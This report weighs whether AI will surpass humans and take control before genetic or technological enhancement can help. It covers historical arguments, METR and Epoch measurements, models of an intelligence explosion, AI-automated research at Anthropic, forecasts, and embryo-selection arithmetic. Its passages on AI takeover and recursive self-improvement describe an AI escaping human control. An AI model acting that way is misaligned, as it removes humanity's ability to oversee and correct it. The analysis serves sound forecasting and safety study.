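# Whether AI will overtake humans and take control before human enhancement matters

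## What the claim says and where it came from

Human enhancement is the use of biological or technical methods to raise people's cognitive ability, such as selecting or editing embryos, treating adults with drugs or gene therapy, or connecting brains to computers. Some people hope that enhancement will let humans keep up with artificial intelligence (AI), or at least steer it. Others reply that AI will surpass human ability, and may take control of society or its resources, before enhancement has any effect. This reply combines a forecast about which development will come first with an argument about the consequences. Parts of it date from the 1950s, and in September 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were arguing over something close to its present form.

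Writers on the subject use its main terms loosely. In this report, general AI means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. A takeover happens when AI systems gain effective control of society or its resources, whether in a week or over decades, and humans cannot take it back.

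### Four steps

The claim contains four steps:

1. Machines pass human ability.
2. They do so before strong enhancement is widespread.
3. Greater ability leads to control.
4. Enhancement would not have changed the outcome.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Progress in AI could stall short of general AI, so the question of which comes first would never arise. General AI could arrive after a generation of selected or edited children has grown up. Machines could outdo people at every task and remain tools, because their makers had solved alignment or people kept firm control of money, weapons and electricity. A small number of enhanced people, far too few to count as "widespread", could still decide the outcome.

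The claim requires all four steps, so it is less likely than any one of them, and someone can be confident that machines will soon surpass humans without being confident in the whole claim. For example, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole claim about 41%.

### What IQ measures

Strong enhancement means a gain of roughly 30 IQ points or more. An IQ test samples reasoning, vocabulary, memory and mental speed, and the score ranks a person against others of the same age. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A gain of 30 points, or two SDs, would move an average person to a level that only about one person in 44 exceeds.

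IQ predicts school results fairly well and success at work less well. It does not measure knowledge of a field, judgement, persistence or honesty, all of which affect whether a clever person does anything useful about AI. IQ scores rank people against other people, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. For the same reason, there is no sound way to say how many IQ points a machine has gained in a year, or to plot human and machine progress on one axis and see where the lines cross.

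### Three things "matter" can mean

Enhancement could matter by letting people keep pace with machines. This is a very demanding standard, because most people, or at least those in charge, would need enhancement, and they would have to keep improving about as fast as machines for as long as machines improve.

Enhancement could also matter if enhanced people fall behind AI but help manage the transition, for example by solving alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. A few hundred people might be enough, but they would have to be adults, trained, and working on the right problem before a deadline nobody knows.

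The prospect of enhancement could also weaken the motive to build general AI. People want very capable machines partly for cures, wealth and answers to problems that look too hard for us. If much abler humans could supply these in forty years, some of those people might be content to wait. This could happen before any enhanced person exists, if the enhancement programme is credible and AI developers or governments find it a good enough reason to hold back.

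Many disputes come from mixing these senses. The fact that children need eighteen years to grow up is a serious objection to keeping pace. When applied to the hope for enhanced alignment researchers, the objection is only as strong as the accompanying forecast for general AI, since there is time to raise and train a cohort if general AI is forty years off. It counts against the argument from motive only if AI developers are too impatient to wait. Likewise, a good case that a few brilliant people could speed up alignment research does not show that humans can remain the most capable minds on the planet.

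### Amplifying intelligence: Ashby and Engelbart

The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described the choice between improving people and building machines very early. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) worried that civilisation had outgrown the understanding of the people who built it. He thought the instinctive remedy, looking for another Napoleon or Archimedes, was hopeless. IQ scores above 150 are scarce and he knew of none above 200, so he concluded that intellect has limits just as muscle does. He supposed that the Romans must sometimes have thought of breeding stronger slaves, but the real gain in power came when Watt harnessed steam. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower and supplies about a tenth of one himself, a ratio of ten thousand to one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would turn an IQ of 100 into a million.

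The scores do not support the conclusion about human bounds. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a normal distribution puts only about one person in 76 billion above 200, so the right-hand end of the chart would be empty regardless of any biological limit. The chart shows how rare such people are under present conditions and does not measure how far deliberate selection or editing could go.

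Ashby's design for the amplifier has held up better. He described solving a problem as selecting from possibilities. Any random source can produce candidates, and the hard part is picking the right one. A person can therefore make a small selection that starts a larger one. For example, someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a selection of one bit, and the secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 others makes a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby's homeostat, a machine of four interacting boxes, worked on this principle. Whenever its four needles left their central positions, it tried new settings from a random stock of about 300,000 until the needles came to rest. Ashby had not foreseen which settings would succeed.

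Ashby imagined applying the same method to a whole country. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and the machine would search for a form of society that was stable under them. Despite the word "amplifier", this is closer to AI than to enhancement, since the machine solves the problem and the person becomes no cleverer. It also raises the alignment problem, because the result depends on which conditions people thought to name. Ashby expected machines to come first. He believed people could start building them at once, and he saw little to gain from breeding.

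In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) used the same word for a system in which the person still solves the problems. He had at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to Ashby, and when he adopted it he added that it did not imply any attempt to raise native human intelligence. Instead, the system as a whole becomes more intelligent, and it includes the person, their tools, language and methods, and the training to use them. To show how much thinking depends on tools, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and larger, and the hand tired. He asked how record-keeping and long written argument would have developed in a civilisation that had nothing better to write with.

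Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. He expected the quickest gains from giving each worker a computer with a screen and new ways of working to suit it, and he proposed using each gain to reach the next. This is an early version of the hope that modest enhancement will help with harder problems later, and it doesn't require waiting for a new generation to grow up. But only the computers in such a system improve quickly, and Engelbart did not consider in his framework what happens when they can do the work without people.

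### Machines that design machines: Good and Vinge

In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the best-known account of how machines could become so much more capable than humans.

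*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. This is close to superintelligence as defined above. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

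The argument assumes that each redesign makes the next one easier, so that growth in ability accelerates. If improvements instead become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, growth slows and may level off. Good's definition does not settle which will happen. If growth does accelerate, hardly any time would separate general AI from superintelligence, so for enhancement to matter, enhanced people would have to be at work before general AI arrived.

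Good still wanted the machine built. He opens his article's abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building it early, and predicts that it will probably use vast artificial neural circuitry. The prospect of abler humans might weaken this survival motive for building AI, though Good did not weigh that alternative. He thought the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none had been built by then.

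The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the comparison between human enhancement and AI as rival routes to greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways such intelligence might arise: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He based this forecast mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware and acknowledged that it could be badly wrong. A minority of researchers at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons were so powerful that computers might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. If so, Vinge thought, greater-than-human intelligence might never arise.

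He leaned against the claim that AI would arrive first. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He said little about genes. Most of his examples were computing projects, including teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and he thought the internet, used as a joint human and machine tool, might lead to superhuman intelligence before anything else did. He expected brain interfaces to be harder. A link through the optic nerve might carry a megabit per second, but it would need a huge number of electrodes placed very precisely.

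Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also safer, but concluded that he could not say so. Enhancing individuals might create a sinister elite, and humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack. He also argued that each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that banning it merely ensures someone else gets it first. If that is right, the promise of smarter children in a few decades will not weaken the motive for AI enough to stop anyone. But the argument assumes that rivals cannot trust each other, so it is weaker to the extent that they can reach agreements and verify compliance.

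He also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-like mind running faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time would probably not produce any human insight.

### Eighteen years against eighteen months: Hawking and Kurzweil

Hawking brought the race to the newspapers through an interview with the German magazine *Focus*. AP's *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) reported his view that people who hoped to compete with AI would have to improve themselves by genetic engineering. Carrell's *Hawking* (2001), in *The Independent*, gave much the same account. Both reports led with genetic engineering but also mentioned his other proposal, a direct connection between brain and computer.

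Hawking's own wording had a different emphasis from the press coverage, which presented him as the champion of genetic engineering. Angelica (2001), in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, obtained that wording from him two weeks later for Kurzweil's website. Hawking had written that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because one must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers double twelve times while one child grows up, a gain of about 4,000 times. Hawking had therefore stated the main objection to relying on genetic engineering himself. The work he called urgent was connecting computers to the brain. He later drew the same contrast between genetic engineering and computers for the *Financial Times*, in remarks that Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise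 of the machines* reproduces.

Kurzweil (2001) had meanwhile answered the newspaper version of the claim in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. He objected that genetic engineering through the birth cycle would be absurdly slow, and that machines would have passed the human level by the time the first engineered generation grew up. He argued that gene therapy for adults would not help either, because a brain built by DNA would still be slow. He put electronic circuits at 100 million times the speed of the connections between neurons. He favoured links to the brain through tiny robots among the neurons, but expected even these to keep pace with AI only until about the middle of the century. After that, he thought, the biological part of a combined mind would be trivial. Unlike Hawking, he did not see human-level AI as something to avoid.

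Kurzweil's point about the birth cycle is a small version of the whole claim, and it is weaker than it looks. A child conceived in the autumn of 2001 turned 18 in 2020, when no machine was near general AI. If a reliable way to raise intelligence through genes had existed when Kurzweil wrote, its first generation would have reached adulthood in time, but none existed. The outcome therefore depends on whether a usable method appears early enough to allow for a childhood and an education before general AI arrives. The argument from circuit speed has a different fault, which is that speed alone does not amount to ability, as the pocket calculator and Vinge's dog both show. The argument is much stronger as a reason to doubt that biology could match machines indefinitely, but that bears only on keeping pace.

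### Bostrom's five paths

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a fuller comparison in the second chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered AI, brain emulation (a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought AI was the most likely to reach true superintelligence first, though he was very uncertain. Emulation needed several technologies that did not yet exist, so he did not expect it within about fifteen years. He thought brain implants were unpromising, partly because surgery is risky and partly because the eyes already supply information faster than the brain can make sense of it.

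He judged biological enhancement clearly feasible, above all through genetic selection, but thought it would be gradual and produce at best weak forms of superintelligence. He thought it could still matter, because more capable scientists would speed up all research, including work on AI and brain emulation. Enhancement that arrived in time might therefore bring superintelligence sooner as well as help people prepare for it. Whether that would be a gain depends on whether it sped up the preparation more than the development of superintelligence.

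## How fast machine ability is growing and when it may pass ours

Researchers mostly measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can finish and by a single score that combines many tests. IQ scores cannot show how fast machines are improving. Both measures have risen quickly since 2024, but they have become harder to interpret because the best models now pass most of the tests.

### How long a task a machine can finish

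METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, devised the task-length measure. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. The tasks took people from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI models, and each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

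A model is less likely to succeed as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the model's results. When b·log t equals a, the chance of success is one half, and that value of t is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without review. Both horizons measure the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or take all night.

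In 2019 the best model could manage tasks that take a person about two seconds. METR (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in April 2025, on METR's original measurement. By April 2026 the best model could manage tasks of roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, which charts AI progress from other groups' data.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's original paper gave seven months for the period since 2019. Globaia reports 129 days for the trend from 2023 onward, and METR's January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024. A working year is about 2,000 hours, nearly seven doublings beyond a horizon of 17 hours. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in spring 2030. At 129 days it would get there in autumn 2028, and at 89 days around the end of 2027.

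The starting point is uncertain too, because METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has few that are long enough. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert. If a model passes most of those, the halfway point lies beyond the data, and a couple of extra successes can move the estimate by hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues noted the problem in the title of METR's latest evaluation of public models, from November 2026, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

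Even a reliable time horizon would cover only part of human work. METR chose software because a computer can check whether the result is right, and it acknowledges that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. No one knows how long a horizon an AI system needs before it can replace a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had built a forecasting model around time horizons, but wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier that year, Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). This change removes more than one and a half doublings of the horizon from the forecast.

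### One score from many tests

The research institute Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025 because models kept reaching top scores on individual tests. The index uses at least four test results for each model and estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. It can therefore compare two models that took different tests, provided enough other models took both. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the gaps between models are meaningful.

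Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia. The first reasoning model scored about 137, and a steady rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached roughly 167, so the newest model is about half a year ahead of that pace. But one model is not enough to show that progress has sped up, and Epoch AI's older scores shift by a few points whenever it recalculates the index.

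Some tests have gone from hard to nearly useless within a few years. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Globaia's chart shows the best score rising from 18% to 98.5%. AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, improved as steeply. On four tests of web browsing, typed computer commands, general computer use and cybersecurity, the best models scored between 1% and 20% in 2024 and now score between 66% and 93%. These gains are real, but developers can train models for the kinds of problem a well-known test contains, so scores usually overstate ability slightly.

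### Why machines can improve faster than brains

A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and each one has to learn to read from scratch. AI developers don't face these limits and can buy more hardware. By Globaia's count, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020, or by a factor of between four and five each year.

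Developers can also copy a trained model, and every copy has all the model's skills from the start. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal research platform in August 2026. Finding and training 30,000 good engineers would take a company years. The copies can also work through the night, and faster chips can run them faster.

In comparing AI with human enhancement, the time between designs may matter most. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its engineers could learn from each model before finishing the next. Someone who selects or edits embryos must wait most of two decades to see the adult result, as Hawking pointed out in 2001.

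None of this adds an ability that the original model lacks, and thirty thousand copies share the same blind spots. But once one machine can do a job well, its owner can get as much of that work done as the hardware allows.

### When better software speeds up its own improvement

Economists' models of research give an exact condition for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Let A be the level of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

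growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and the exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but the true value is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers the companies hire. If AI does it, R rises with A. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

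Suppose that λ is 0.8, β is 0.5, and the first doubling of A takes a year. Each later doubling then takes 81% as long as the one before, and the formula gives an infinite A after about five years and four months. Real software would reach physical limits long before that, but it could improve enormously first. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and the fifth takes more than two years.

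The simplest case overstates how fast machine ability would grow, because AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips, whose supply does not grow just because software improves. If R rises only as A^s, with s below 1, then growth accelerates only if s·λ is greater than β. Any job that only people can do limits growth in a similar way. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR worked through an extreme case in which coding becomes instant and free. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, their output can at most double.

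Nobody outside the leading companies knows the two exponents, λ and β, for today's AI, but past progress gives some idea of their ratio. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, λ divided by β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software doubles twice as often as effort, for example, the ratio is two. Some estimates for older kinds of software, such as chess engines and image recognition, are above one and others are below. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, the companies keep their effort figures secret, and it is hard to separate the effects of better software from those of more computing power and better data.

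### AI at work on AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of how far it had automated its own work. It divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, on a scale from no AI to full automation. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to Globaia. Claude "led" a task if it took a high-level request and did most of the work, and a person approved the result. Claude did none of the work without people.

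Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness, but the check against staff ratings was reassuring. Claude's ratings matched the staff's exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The bigger problem is that doing a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress. Epoch AI's separate map of research jobs shows AI leading on writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide the computing power.

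METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's progress had sped up, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

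METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by assisting researchers. The Indian Express reports that staff who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Some of the gap between 12 and 2 must be optimism, since people judge their own productivity badly. The rest is what one would expect if coding had become much faster but experiments had not.

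There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the doubling. When METR added models from other companies to the trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with rivals, or the rivals' earlier models may have been better tuned to these tests. Mowshowitz concedes that, from released models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His agreement adds little independent support, because he and METR were looking at the same private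 data.

The data also fit two different futures. In one, AI assistance gave Anthropic a single boost and it continues at the new pace, so 2027 brings about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. In the other, each gain speeds up the next, as in the formula when λ is greater than β, and 2027 brings four or five years' worth, according to the forecasts that Globaia reports. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration within 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information came in. Its analysis of them is among the parts that Anthropic removed.

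Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed this threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### What the forecasters expect

Forecasters of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, often disagree because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses narrower milestones. An automated coder is an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is so capable that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating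 AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. This is somewhat beyond general AI, which only has to match skilled people. A superhuman AI researcher might fall short of general AI, but could presumably help build it.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028. In August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report then changed the group's view sharply. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

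If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone has sped progress up about 1.7 times. In August, even with the most aggressive settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. A 1.7-times speedup in progress is also a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research depends on more than staff. When the group kept only the model runs that fitted the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, such as extending Anthropic's automation ratings, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

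A forecast that moves this far because of one report depends on that report being right. Globaia cites three writers at the publication *Scheme* who estimated that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if the jump came from one bigger training run and the real speed-up was only 1.2 to 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gave the superhuman AI researcher a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people did something to slow progress. These forecasters read each other and were reacting to the same findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Still, the recent findings pointed to faster progress than expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who also follows AI research closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

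### Have the machines only copied us?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment and now promotes genetic enhancement, thinks people are far too sure that AGI is near. He means a demanding kind of AGI, one that can improve itself and would likely take over the world shortly after someone creates it. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he objects to people being, say, more than 80% confident that it will arrive within 15 years. An 80% chance requires a hazard rate (the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before) of a little over 10%. At a constant 5% a year, the chance within 15 years is about 54%.

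His argument uses psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill someone has accumulated, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. People used fluid intelligence to build up the world's stock of skill and wrote much of it down, and AI companies trained models on the result. Models are therefore good mainly at things for which there is plenty of human material. They also need far more examples than a person does, and they rarely come up with good new concepts. If copying explains most of the rapid rise in their ability, the rise does not show that researchers have found the ideas needed for AGI. The trend would then reflect how fast machines are absorbing what people already know, and progress might slow as they run out of it.

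The ARC-AGI-1 scores are evidence against the crudest version of this, in which a model only retrieves answers that someone has already written. The test's puzzles are new to the solver, and the best model now gets nearly all of them right. But the puzzles share a format, and a developer can generate thousands of practice puzzles in that format. A model could therefore score nearly perfectly after extensive practice and still learn inefficiently, as Benson-Tilsen claims. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a complex board game for measuring whether models learn from experience. Models struggled to do so in July, which supports his claim more directly, though stronger models have appeared since then.

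Reinforcement learning is a greater problem for Benson-Tilsen's explanation. A model attempts a task many times, a computer scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever worked. The person who set the task need not know how to solve it, so the model can learn a skill that nobody demonstrated. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this contributes but treats copying as the main explanation. The Capabilities Index gives some reason to doubt him. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, and those models have raised the top score more than twice as fast as models without reasoning have improved. He could reply that the new training mostly draws out skills the models had already absorbed from human text. His case depends heavily on how much of the gain is new skill and how much is better use of old skill, which nobody has shown publicly.

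People still do much of the work of inventing training tasks and ways to score them. If AI systems took over that work, they could find a gap in their own abilities, write tasks to fill it, and train a successor without it. Each model would still learn slowly, but skill would accumulate from one model to the next without human help. That might be enough for general AI even if no model ever learned as efficiently as a child. The process could also take many years to become fast, because each lesson would have to wait for a new round of training.

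Benson-Tilsen also expects AI to do little for the most important kinds of research, because coding was never their bottleneck. METR's doubling does not refute this, since it concerns well-specified tasks, which a company can get better at very quickly without any deep new idea. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". If those signs turn into results that the researchers consider important, this part of his argument will fail.

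He makes a good case against near-certainty, but he does not show that any ideas are missing, or that missing ones would be hard to find. Someone could accept all his points and still think AGI within ten years more likely than not. His definition of AGI is also demanding enough that machines could surpass most people well before meeting it. Most skilled work applies existing knowledge, so a system that had absorbed nearly all of that knowledge but could add little to it could do most skilled jobs while people still made the discoveries.

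## Raising intelligence through embryo selection and gene editing

A weak form of genetic enhancement is already on sale. In September 2026 Kian Sadeghi, founder of the New York company Nucleus Genomics, announced new models for scoring IVF embryos. "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too," he wrote, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), and he claimed that the models could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That would be nearly half of strong enhancement, but the company's own figures imply that parents should expect a gain of about 7 points, and only if they have ten usable embryos to choose from. Gains of 30 points or more would need methods that nobody has yet made to work in humans.

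### How a polygenic score works

Differences in IQ come partly from thousands of genetic variants, which are places in the genome where one person's DNA commonly differs from another's. Almost every variant has a tiny effect. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding these effects up. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and estimate, for each variant, how much higher people score on average for every copy they carry. The score for a new person is then:

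S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), and β is the estimated effect of one copy. Nucleus's intelligence model uses about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Geneticists have firmly linked only about 600 common variants to cognitive ability. Most of the seven million contribute almost nothing, or stand in for a neighbouring variant that people usually inherit with them.

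The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out that these models are little more than weighted sums, though companies like to mention AI when describing them. It also notes that most scores are weak. Scores that researchers built for 813 traits, using data from about 269,000 British volunteers, explained 1.6% of the variance on average. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and a score that explains all of it would predict the trait perfectly.) Scores for intelligence do better, and *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) puts the best results for cognitive abilities at 11% among unrelated people.

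Some of that 11% may have nothing to do with how genes affect the brain. If a variant happens to be common in families with money and many books, it will predict good test results even if the money and books are what help the children. Siblings grow up in the same home, and chance decides which of them gets which copy of each gene. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers therefore test a genetic score on pairs of siblings to see how much of its predictive power remains. Only that remaining power is useful for choosing between a couple's embryos, because they are siblings too, though for many other purposes it doesn't matter why a score works.

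### What choosing an embryo gains

In IVF, doctors collect eggs from the woman and fertilise them in a laboratory. After about five days, staff take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. A company calculates a score for each embryo, and the parents decide which one to implant. Nobody alters any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

Three numbers determine the average gain:

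expected gain = i(n) × σ × r

The first, i(n), is how far the highest of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The second, σ, is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. The variance of IQ in the population is 15², or 225. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, half of that variance, 112.5, lies within families, so σ is √112.5, or about 10.6 points. The third, r, is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. Nucleus says that its score explains 19% of the variance between siblings, which would make r √0.19, or about 0.44.

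Ten embryos therefore give 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.44, or about 7 points, and five give about 5. Freedom Bunker found the same gains in the company's white paper. The advertised figure, 14.3 points for ten embryos, is the expected gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest, so it applies only to parents who would otherwise implant the lowest-scoring one. That gap is twice the gain over the average embryo, because the lowest score should fall as far below the average as the highest rises above it.

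Genetic variance among siblings is only half of the variance in the population, as critics sometimes point out (for example, in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*). The formula already accounts for this by using 10.6 points instead of 15, so there is no need to halve the answer as well.

An individual child's gain could differ widely from the 7-point average. Given two embryos, the one with the higher score would grow up to have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even if parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the child's IQ would fall below the average of the possible siblings slightly less than a quarter of the time.

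Many couples also have fewer than ten embryos. With two, the expected gain is about 2.6 IQ points. The best embryo may also fail to implant, and in a batch of five, having to use the second-best cuts the expected gain from over 5 points to a little over 2. Parents can pay for more rounds of IVF, but each extra embryo adds less than the one before. A hundred embryos would give a gain of under 12 points, and a gain of 30 would take more than ten billion embryos.

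### Whether the 19% is right

The dispute is mainly about r. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Or Zuk and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, published in the journal *Cell*, that screening would gain about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. Under the formula, these figures imply that the score explained only about 4% of the variance between siblings. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, also estimated a gain of about 3 points from ten embryos with the best score of 2016. Nucleus is thus claiming that its score explains nearly five times as much variance, which would slightly more than double the gain because the gain depends on the square root of the variance explained.

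An increase of that size is plausible, since studies have grown much larger. The training data for Nucleus's score came from about 500,000 people. The claim also fits the white paper's estimate that the score captures about 62% of the variance in ability that comes from common variants. Branwen estimated that selecting among ten embryos with a perfect common-variant score would add at most 9 points. Multiplying 9 by the square root of 0.62 gives 7.1. The company's figures are therefore consistent with each other, though they all come from the company itself.

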